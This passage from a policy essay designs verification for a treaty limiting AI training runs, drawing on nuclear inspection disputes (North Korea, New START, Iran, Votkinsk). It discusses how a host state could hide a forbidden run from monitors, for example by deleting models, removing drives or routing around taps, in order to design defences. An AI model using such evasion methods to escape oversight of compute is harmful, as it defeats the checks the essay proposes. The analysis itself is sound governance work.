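In 24 days, 20 altered racks perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 30 percent of a forbidden run. If A had started the run 56 days before B's request, it would finish on the day B's inspectors came in. With 67 or more altered racks, A could start on the day of the request and still finish by then.

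Evidence of forbidden computing is also easier to remove than traces of uranium. During the 2015 debate over the Iran deal, its defenders, including US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, argued that Iran could not remove every trace of uranium work in 24 days. Critics replied that evidence of work without uranium, such as some tests with explosives, might disappear in that time. A forbidden training run is more like those explosives tests, because A could delete the finished model from the racks and put everything back where it belonged.

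A could not restore B's original seals, however, which suggests setting two deadlines for the inspection. B's team should be able to examine the outside of the racks within an hour or two of asking, because it would see little that A needed to hide. Opening a rack could wait while the two sides negotiated. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may start taking samples and readings around the perimeter as soon as they reach it, while they are still negotiating access to the inside.

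They may also watch the exits. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and the inspectors can later examine departing traffic. The rules exempt private cars and people on foot. A could not use that exemption to remove 20 racks, but an engineer could walk out with a trained model on a pocket-sized drive. B should therefore have the right to confirm, by reading a meter outside the racks, that the disputed ones stay switched off until its inspectors get in.

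### North Korea, 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, and the particles they collected pointed to several rounds of separation. North Korea might therefore have had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste, and samples of the waste could have settled the question.

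In February 1993 the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea answered that they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme, and it objected to the use of a hostile country's intelligence. The board backed Blix on 25 February and gave North Korea about a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board found it non-compliant on 1 April and reported it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, after talks with the United States and one day before it would have taken effect.

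The fuel rods in the Yongbyon reactor could still have provided substitute evidence. They carried a physical record of how long they had been inside, so measuring selected rods would have shown whether North Korea had removed an earlier load. In May 1994 the reactor's operators began to unload about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors select and set aside the ones they needed. Within weeks the agency reported that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. This part of the case is the most useful to B, because a host that contests one inspection may meanwhile be destroying the evidence that could replace it.

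The IAEA stopped most technical aid to North Korea in June 1994, and North Korea withdrew from the agency. In October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The agreement put off full compliance with safeguards until the reactor project was well advanced. Nobody finished the reactors, and the IAEA never carried out the special inspection.

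The refusal led to a formal finding against North Korea and the loss of some technical aid, but North Korea kept its secret and gained a bargaining position that a country with nothing to hide would not have had. The freeze also benefited its rivals, since it kept inspectors at Yongbyon for eight years. But after a result like this, B would find it hard to tell its own parliament that a rule against refusing inspections had worked.

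### New START, 2022 to 2026

New START, a treaty signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Either side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt. It cited a provision for exceptional circumstances and complained that Western restrictions on flights and visas would keep its own inspectors from reaching American bases.

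At that point Russia could still present its conduct as a justified delay. The treaty's joint commission, due to meet in Cairo at the end of November, was the obvious place to test that justification, but Russia called off the meeting at the last moment. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia non-compliant for refusing inspections and refusing to meet, but did not accuse it of having too many warheads.

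On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data and notifications, and in June it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

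The main consequence for Russia was losing its visits to American bases and the data that came with them. No international body punished it. Both countries still had satellites, which can count missile silos but not the warheads on a missile, and by the end Washington could no longer confirm Russia's warhead count. Satellites would be limited in the same way over A's data center. They could see the building, and its heat and power use would show that it was busy, but a forbidden run looks much like any other work from above.

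Of the three refusals, this one is closest to the case of A and B, because two rivals were inspecting each other and neither could appeal to a higher authority. The immediate penalty for refusing an inspection is that the other side refuses inspections too. That deters A only as long as A cares what B is doing. If A has decided to race ahead, it may accept losing access to B's sites in order to keep B's inspectors out of its own.

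### Iran since 2023

Iran began by using a power it undoubtedly had, the right to object to inspectors. Its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1974), follows the pattern that lets a state do this at any time. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors after the United States and European governments criticised it at the agency's board. According to the IAEA, these inspectors made up about a third of its most experienced group in the country. Director General Rafael Grossi accepted that the agreement formally allowed the withdrawal but condemned it as an unprecedented step that seriously affected the agency's work.

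Iran later said it would consider four experienced replacements, but it did not accept them after the board passed a resolution against it in November 2024. By then, the two rounds of rejections looked more like retaliation for criticism than objections to individual inspectors. Timing is a fair test of when rejections become evidence against a host, because a host with a real complaint about an inspector does not need to time it to a vote.

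After the attacks of June 2025 and the law suspending cooperation, the dispute shifted from inspectors to sites. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said the new law required the government to decide each request in coordination with the Supreme National Security Council, according to *Grossi*, a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA. A national approval step like this is harmless if the answer arrives before the deadline, but without a deadline it lets the government refuse a request by never answering it.

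The spokesman also said that the situation was not normal, and the IAEA has acknowledged this. If a state concludes that unusual circumstances require wider limits on access, the model agreement requires the state and the agency to promptly make arrangements that still let the agency do its job. War damage can therefore justify a different route through a plant, protective clothing or a later date, but not an indefinite absence of inspectors.

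By November 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat reports, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister of Iran, had ruled out visits to the damaged plants until the war had permanently ended and the United States had met Iran's demands. In a report covered by Hürriyet Daily News, the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) found that the reported extracts contained no timetable accepted by Iran.

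The harm Iran has suffered by shutting out inspectors is hard to separate from the harm done by the wider conflict. The board's referral to the Security Council in September 2026 was the first in 20 years, but UN sanctions had already returned in 2025. The bombing also began while inspectors were still in the country, so Iranian officials can argue that admitting them did not make Iran safer. But if Iran has diverted nothing, it has shut out the only witnesses other governments might believe. An innocent A would also lose such witnesses if it closed its halls after an attack.

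### A military secret in one rack

B should expect to hear North Korea's 1993 answer more often than any other. Suppose B's random draw picks rack 612, and A's duty officer stops the inspectors, saying that the rack runs a finished model for air defence. The claim may well be true, but A loses nothing by making it, and B cannot check it without seeing what A wants to hide.

B should first work out how much harm the delay could do. One rack alone would need about 4.4 years for a forbidden run, so a few weeks of argument over it would carry little risk. Twenty such racks would need only about 11 weeks. Delay is also more serious for a rack with a monitor inside, which A should never be allowed to use for secret work. The agreement could cap the exception at five racks at a time and 30 days each. Those five racks could complete about 9 percent of a forbidden run before B inspected them.

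Managed access would probably settle most cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host log off its computers and cover them. This hardly matters in a chemical plant, because the inspectors are looking for chemicals. At A's site they are there to inspect the computer itself, so A could cover screens, labels and neighbouring racks but not the accelerators' connections. New START is a better model, because its inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape.

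The secret A needs to protect is the model, which it can remove before the rack is opened. A could move the air defence work to a spare rack, switch rack 612 off and take out its drives. Switching the rack off would also clear its working memory. The inspectors could then choose any five of the rack's 18 server trays to open, another method that the chemical weapons rules suggest for sensitive buildings. If A had altered three trays, the inspectors would have about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If A replied that the hardware itself was secret, B would have reason to worry, because B had examined and recorded the hardware before sealing it, and secret parts would mean that someone had changed it since.

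A may say that it cannot stop the rack even for a few hours. B then needs other evidence to tell whether the rack is doing military work on its own or helping with a forbidden run. The rack's cables are the best evidence, because a finished model that fits in one rack can answer questions over a single slow line. A could unplug rack 612 from the rest of the cluster while B watched, leaving only that line, with a monitor on it. This would remove the rack from any forbidden run while barely disrupting honest use. It would not show what the rack had done before, so B would still want the tap's earlier record.

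More detailed evidence could do harm. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each additional measure of assurance may expose valuable information, and that better analysis makes both detection and unwanted inference easier. A second-by-second record of the rack's power use might show B when A's air defences were busy, while a daily total would be enough to confirm that the rack ran at the level A declared. The two sides should agree on the least detailed measurement that is enough to answer the question, and B should have to delete any data beyond that.

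The remaining option is a third-party inspector. The chemical weapons rules bar nationals of the accusing and accused states from a challenge team. The accuser may propose an observer, and if the host turns him away, the final report records the refusal. For rack 612, an engineer from C could open the trays alone and tell B only whether they matched the record. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the rack has been altered, and C's engineer would wrongly clear an altered rack one time in ten and wrongly report a sound rack as altered one time in a hundred. A clean report would reduce B's estimate to about 1 percent. If C's government would clear A whatever its engineer found, the report would leave B's estimate at 10 percent, and A would have revealed something about its air defences to C without reassuring B.

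These options need a short timetable. B could see the seals and cables on the day of the request, open the trays within three days, and send C's engineer within a week if A would not admit B's own. If A rejected all of this, B would treat the rack's computing since its last inspection as unaccounted for and take the matter to whoever settles disputes.

If B drew a rack that A had altered, A would still be tempted to claim falsely that it held a military secret. To prevent that, A should list its military racks in advance and give B a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, as with the daily records of seals and positions. B would learn that a rack was on the list only after drawing it. If A had listed ten racks, a random sample of 23 would include at least one of them on about one visit in five. If A claimed a military secret in a rack that was not on its list, B could treat the claim as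 a refusal from the first hour.

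## Settling a dispute: who decides and what happens meanwhile

Suppose B's inspectors find a network cable in A's data hall that isn't on any of the agreed drawings. It connects 100 racks to another group of machines. A's engineers say contractors forgot to remove it after a test, but B suspects a forbidden training run. Questions and extra checks don't settle the disagreement, so someone else has to decide. If the 100 racks keep working in the meantime, they could finish a training run in about 16 days.

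### Four decisions in one dispute

Engineers can establish whether the cable carried data, how much, and since when. Whether it broke the agreement is a legal question, because it may be unclear whether a ban on "undeclared links" covers a cable that carried nothing. A's immediate obligations must be decided before either question is answered. The penalty is a political choice, and the governments that impose it must deal with the consequences.

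These decisions call for different amounts of evidence. Pausing 100 racks for 24 days would cost A about $8.3 million at $2 an accelerator-hour. If a forbidden run would do $1 billion of harm, even a 1 percent chance of preventing one would justify the pause, but nobody would confiscate the racks on a 1 percent suspicion. A body that took all four decisions in a single vote would have to use one standard of proof, so it would either punish on weak evidence or leave the racks running until it was sure.

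### Five kinds of body

A private bilateral commission consists of delegates from A and B. A technical panel consists of engineers, perhaps including one from C, and rules only on facts. A voting board represents many member states. An arbitral tribunal usually has one arbitrator from each side and a chairman, and its ruling binds both. The UN Security Council has 15 members and can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

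| Body | Speed | Expertise | Secrecy | How a party can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral commission | Days, if both sides want a settlement | Good, if delegates bring engineers | High until someone leaks | By staying away |
| Technical panel | Days | Best on facts, little on law | High | By withholding access or records |
| Voting board | Weeks to years | Diplomats, advised by inspectors | Closed meetings, but votes soon become public | By winning enough votes |
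| Arbitration | Months | Legal, with engineers as witnesses | As high as the parties agree | By ignoring the ruling |
| Security Council | No general deadline | Political | Public votes | By the veto of one permanent member |

If A and B were the United States and China, either could veto Security Council sanctions against itself. Both are permanent members, and the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on sanctions. A bilateral commission would be easier to set up, but either country could stop its work, as Russia did with the New START commission by calling off a meeting.

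### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and must report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The agency's General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds majority.

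The board has more choice than its duty to report suggests, because the Statute never defines non-compliance. Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*, note that the word does not appear in the 1972 model agreement either. They describe six cases that the board had reported to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. The reports on Romania and Libya were for information only. In other cases the board found a violation but did not refer the state to the Council, apparently because the state cooperated quickly or members were not very worried.

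Iran's recent case shows how long this discretion can last. The referral came 15 months after the June 2025 finding and needed a separate resolution, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions; Russia and China voted against it. Either country could have stopped it alone in the Security Council, which is why Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

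Iran's envoy also linked the earlier finding to the Israeli attacks that began the next day, calling them proof of a "hidden agenda" among the resolution's sponsors, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. The timing does not show that the vote caused the bombing, but a host that expects a formal finding to lead to an attack will resist any procedure that could produce such a finding.

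The board can also demand "essential and urgent" action before it makes any finding. VOA's *Urgent That Iran Complies With Nuclear Obligations* reports that it did so on 17 November 2022, when it told Iran to explain uranium particles at three undeclared locations. Iran's failure to explain such traces led to the non-compliance finding almost 31 months later.

Under the IAEA's older safeguards rules, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, only the board can ask a state to halt work at a plant, and only by explicit decision. That protects reactors from overzealous inspectors, but waiting for a board decision would be too slow for A's site, where 1,000 racks could finish a run in 39 hours. An AI agreement would have to authorise some kinds of pause in advance.

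### The arbitration clause

The 1972 model agreement also lets either the state or the IAEA take a dispute about the agreement's meaning or application to arbitration. Each names an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators choose a chairman. If one party has not named an arbitrator within 30 days, either party can ask the president of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, to appoint one. Either can also ask the president to appoint a chairman if the arbitrators have not chosen one after another 30 days. A decision needs the support of two of the three arbitrators and binds both parties.

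If the board finds that the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, the tribunal may not review that finding. Fisher and Mayhew report that the negotiators considered allowing review but decided against it, to protect the board's power to judge non-compliance. This exception covers the most serious disputes, including all six cases that the board had sent to the Security Council.

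Nobody had used the arbitration clause at the time of Fisher and Mayhew's review, and the later dispute over Iran went to the board. Fisher and Mayhew suggest that arbitration could still suit a narrower problem, such as a state that obstructs inspectors for a long time. But they also see why both sides avoid it, since a win for the state would hurt the IAEA's credibility and might lead other states to bring weak cases.

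A and B could use arbitration to decide whether an unused test cable counts as an undeclared link. But a reluctant party can delay the formation of a tribunal for 60 days, which is too long because 100 racks could complete more than three forbidden runs in that time. To avoid this delay, A and B should agree on a list of arbitrators when they sign the agreement and draw three by lot when a dispute begins. Claims for damage, such as a coolant pipe that B's inspector breaks, should go through a separate procedure. The model agreement leaves them to ordinary international law.

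### An X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of about 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To check compliance, some 30 Americans lived at the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant at Magna in Utah. The United States built CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar, to confirm that missiles leaving Votkinsk were SS-25s, which the treaty allowed, and not the closely related SS-20s, which it banned.

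In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready, but the Soviets disagreed. An official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists lists their concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. They also wanted to be sure that the machine would photograph only as much of the missile as was needed to establish the missile's size, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990).

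On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. The Americans measured it and asked for a scan, which the Soviets refused. Both sides then agreed to move the railcar into a building inside the American compound. They watched it together for eight days while their governments talked.

On 9 March the Soviets announced that the railcar was leaving without a scan. The American commander objected and used a treaty right to have the missile's canister opened. Lifflander (2015) recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that he and the other inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, where an SS-20 has two. Two more railcars then left after only manual inspection.

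US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Each government sent a small team of experts, who spent five days at the plant. They agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine work. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning the railcars. According to Lifflander, the United States called the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

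A diplomatic body, the Special Verification Commission in Geneva, supported the experts. Problems at the factory gates normally went from the site to the two governments and then to the commission, where the two sides met privately, according to an earlier chapter of the history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The American team's leader was the Defense Secretary's representative to the commission, so he could look at the machine himself and also knew what his government would accept.

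### The Iran deal's dispute process

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set fixed deadlines for settling disputes. A member that thought another had broken its commitments could take the matter to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it, and then to foreign ministers, who had 15 more. A three-person advisory board could give a non-binding opinion, which the commission had up to five days to consider. A member that was still dissatisfied could stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

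The notice started "snapback", which reversed the usual effect of the veto. Normally a permanent member can protect an ally by vetoing sanctions. Under the deal, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and no member could veto their return.

The deadlines were less firm in practice. Britain, France and Germany opened the process in January 2020, let the talks run past the time limits, and notified the Council only in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted needed nine votes and got four, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria, according to *HĐBA LHQ bác bỏ nghị quyết ngăn tái áp đặt trừng phạt* in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. The sanctions returned on 27 September 2025.

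Russia and China denied that the UN sanctions on Iran had returned. In the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, Russia's representative argues that the United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018 and that the three European states had lost their right to complain by breaking it themselves. Russia and China hold that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025, when the resolution behind the deal expired.

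The reversed veto covered only the return of the sanctions, and the Council still needed ordinary votes and agreements to supervise them. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Council's sanctions committee had no chair and could not work. China and Russia had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts, and on 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* reports that the sanctions were still formally in effect, including an arms embargo and a freeze on Iranian assets abroad. When A and B agree in advance that a penalty will start, they should therefore also agree who will carry it out.

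### Why the X-ray dispute was easier to settle

At Votkinsk both sides knew what had happened but disagreed about whether one machine was ready. Engineers could change the machine, and neither government had to admit to cheating. The Iran dispute was about Iran's conduct over several years, its accusers' conduct, and the return of sanctions on its whole economy.

The evidence at Votkinsk also stayed intact, because a missile in a guarded railcar does not change in eight days. The treaty also gave the inspectors a substitute for the scan. Iran, however, continued to enrich uranium during most of its dispute. A's disputed racks would likewise keep computing unless somebody stopped them, and opening a rack would not show what it had computed the week before.

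The two governments also had similar things to lose. Each had inspectors at the other's factory, and both hoped to sign further arms agreements that year. Under the Iran deal, by contrast, inspectors visited only Iran, and the United States had already withdrawn.

The four decisions were mostly separate at Votkinsk. Inspectors established the facts, the two sides held the railcar for a time, experts fixed the procedure, and no penalty followed. In the Iran deal, one member's notice could lead directly to the full penalty. The Council voted only on whether to keep sanctions lifted, not on whether Iran had broken the deal. This made the process hard to block, but it meant Russia and China could say that nobody had established a breach.

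Votkinsk is still only partly reassuring. The Soviets ended the joint hold when they chose to, and three missiles left without a scan. The delay also cost far less than it would here. Lifflander recalls that the factory's fines for late delivery were $27,000, whereas stopping 100 racks for eight days would cost A about $2.8 million.

### A procedure for A, B and C

A and B could combine a technical panel like the one at Votkinsk with deadlines like those in the Iran deal. The following timetable, which no state has tested, gives each decision to a different group.

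| Time after the complaint | Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Save the evidence and begin interim measures | A, under rules fixed in advance |
| 24 hours | Confirm, narrow or lift the measures | C's duty officer |
| 5 days | What happened | One engineer each from A, B and C |
| 12 days | Whether it broke the agreement | Three arbitrators from the agreed list |
| 24 days | What penalty follows | A and B, with a default penalty if they disagree |

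Missing a deadline should count against the side that causes the delay. If A withholds its records, the engineers should report on day five that they cannot account for the racks' work. If B does not send its engineer or explain its complaint, the complaint should lapse. Any extension should require the consent of both A and B, and the interim measures should continue meanwhile.

**Evidence.** Stopping a rack can destroy evidence, because cutting the power erases its working memory. A should first copy the memory of the disputed racks to sealed storage, encrypted so that neither side can read it alone. If each of the 7,200 accelerators has 288 gigabytes of memory, the copy would be about 2 petabytes and would take about 35 minutes to save at 1 terabyte a second. The site would have to install the storage before any dispute arose. A should also keep the tap's records, the data behind them,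 the camera recordings and the cable itself.

**Burden of proof.** Harack and colleagues list the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges of AI verification. A cannot easily show that it never made a forbidden run, and B would need records that only A has to show that it did. IAEA rules place much of this burden on the host. New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards* points out that the board does not have to show that diversion took place, but need only find that the agency cannot verify that there has been none. Before acting, the board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

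Fisher and Mayhew consider it too broad to define non-compliance as an inability to verify, because that could cover a state whose plants are in a war zone. In the case of the cable, the burden of proof could shift in steps. B would first have to show a specific anomaly, and the cable is one. A would then have to account for the racks' work. If A could not, that would justify closer monitoring and some loss of computing time, but not a finding that A had cheated.

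A severe penalty should require much stronger evidence, perhaps a 90 percent probability of a forbidden run. In the earlier example, a broken seal and a gap in a camera's recording together gave a probability of 71 to 89 percent, which would justify a long pause but not the severe penalty. Refusal to cooperate is easier to prove than a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation in itself and also presume that it indicates a more serious violation.

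### What the racks may do meanwhile

Interim measures matter more than the speed of the final ruling. The full site performs about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 24 days, enough for 15 forbidden runs. If the 100 disputed racks are stopped during that time, the delay costs money, but no forbidden model is trained on them.

| Measure for 100 racks over 24 days | Forbidden runs still possible | Cost to an innocent A | Main weakness |
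|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | None on these racks | About $8.3 million | A may continue the run elsewhere |
| Extra monitoring | Up to 1.5, if the monitors miss them | Small | B must trust and install the monitors |
| Outputs under two keys | Up to 1.5, but A cannot take the model out through the network | Delayed results | The model remains readable inside the racks |

**Pausing the disputed racks.** A pause is the easiest measure to check, because a power meter can show that the racks are off. It works best when B knows which racks are in doubt. If the cable leads to another 200 racks, A could move a saved copy of the unfinished model there and continue training it. Until the engineers have traced the cable, the pause should cover every rack it can reach, and A should send no saved files from the disputed racks to the rest of the site.

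**Extra monitoring.** B could add a second tap, station inspectors in the hall and rerun more samples of the recorded work. If a tenth of that work were forbidden, 44 random samples would have a 99 percent chance of including some of the forbidden work. This is the least disruptive measure for racks that run hospital software or other services. But it can only detect a violation, not prevent it, and it fails if A has found a way around the taps. B would need time to bring in new equipment, and A would need time to certify it, so the two states should check spare monitors in advance and keep them at the site.

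**Holding the outputs.** The racks could keep working behind a two-key gateway like the one described earlier, which encrypts everything that leaves. A's key would open the outer layer of encryption, and B's key would open the inner layer. A would store the encrypted files, so B would never receive them. If A won the dispute, B would hand over its key. If A lost, B would destroy its key, making the stored files useless.

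B could withhold its key as leverage after losing a dispute. To prevent this, B could deposit a copy with C at the start, under a key-sharing rule like those for joint custody. A would then need C's help, but not B's.

Two-key encryption suits a training run, which produces a file that A wants at the end, but not a service that must answer users within seconds. For racks running such a service, the gateway could let unencrypted answers out over a deliberately slow line. At 1 megabyte a second, the line could carry text to about 5,000 people at once if each received 200 bytes a second. Sending out a 2-terabyte model file would take about 23 days, or about six if A compressed it to a quarter of its size, so the line would have to be slower in a long dispute.

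The gateway also cannot stop a technician from carrying a drive out. At the earlier estimate of 4,100 repairs a year for the whole site, 100 racks would need about 27 repairs in 24 days. A should leave failed servers switched off during the dispute, or open the racks only while B's inspector watches. If A seized the building, it could read the model in the racks' memory. Only pausing the run before it finished would have prevented that.

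The best choice depends on how much of the site is in doubt. If the dispute covers 100 racks that train models, pausing them is cheap enough to be the default. If B's complaint is about the main monitor, it covers all 1,000 racks, and pausing them for 24 days would cost about $83 million and stop every service at the site. In that case, A should immediately lock the outputs, pause the racks that do not serve users, and restart those racks in groups as B's inspectors clear them.

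### The host's fear of malicious complaints

A will object that B could use a pause to sabotage A's work without touching a rack. Suppose A is six weeks ahead of B in a permitted project that depends on the disputed racks. A 24-day pause would erase more than half of that lead. B might also file a complaint during a military crisis, when A most needs its computers. Paying A $8.3 million afterwards would not restore its lead, and B might consider the delay worth the money.

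Quick review by C would reduce the computing time A loses to false complaints. Suppose B files ten false complaints in a year, each pausing 100 racks. C rejects nine of them after one day each, and the engineers clear A of the tenth on day five. A loses 1,400 rack-days, or about 0.4 percent of the site's yearly capacity. Without C or the engineers, each pause would last 24 days, and A would lose 24,000 rack-days, or 6.6 percent.

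That calculation assumes that C is honest. If C always supported B, all ten pauses would last at least until the engineers reported, and A would lose 5,000 rack-days. The agreement could limit the pauses B obtains through failed complaints to 5,000 rack-days a year. Pauses after a confirmed anomaly should not count towards the limit, or A could use up B's allowance by leaving harmless cables around the hall.

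The agreement could also require B to stop 100 of its own racks whenever it asked A to stop 100. A false complaint would then slow both projects. This would deter B better than a fine, because B would lose computing time, which is what it hoped to take from A. But B might also hesitate to report a real violation. B should therefore be free to restart its racks once C's duty officer has confirmed that the cable exists and isn't on any drawing, which should take a day. If the two sites differ greatly in size, it would be fairer for both to stop the same share of their racks than the same number.

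Even with these protections, a pause during a crisis could lead to deaths if the racks supported air defence. Racks on A's advance list of military machines should therefore keep working after A disconnects them from the others, within the limits for that exception. B also should not be able to stop any rack by sending a command. A's own staff should switch the racks off, and B should read the meter. If A refuses, B learns within hours that A has broken the rule on interim measures, but B cannot force the racks to stop.

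### Remedies

The IAEA's remedies have little force against a country that needs nothing from the agency. A state with its own advanced chips might likewise not need an AI agency, so A and B would have to base their penalties on the computing time, inspection rights and limits on work that each already controls for the other.

If the cable carried no data, A should correct its drawings and pay for extra inspections. If A cannot account for ten days of work on the 100 racks, it could offset those 1,000 rack-days by switching off 100 racks for another ten days, at a cost of about $3.5 million. Nobody would have to prove intent, and both governments could describe the shutdown as bookkeeping.

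Repayment is too weak a penalty for a proven forbidden run because A would still have the model. The agreement could require A to delete it, but B could never be sure that no copy had left the building. The penalty would have to leave A worse off for having done the run, even if A kept a copy. Losing the use of 100 racks for a year would cost A about $126 million, and the loss could continue until A had accounted for all its remaining racks. The agreement should state the condition for ending the penalty, so that the parties don't later dispute whether it is still in force, as happened with the sanctions on Iran.

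The agreement should make A forfeit racks first, and release B from its own limits only if A refuses to switch those racks off. B may prefer immediate release, the usual response when a rival breaks a treaty. That would deter A more strongly, and B could act on it without anyone's help. But if B then trained a forbidden model too, there would be two such models instead of one.
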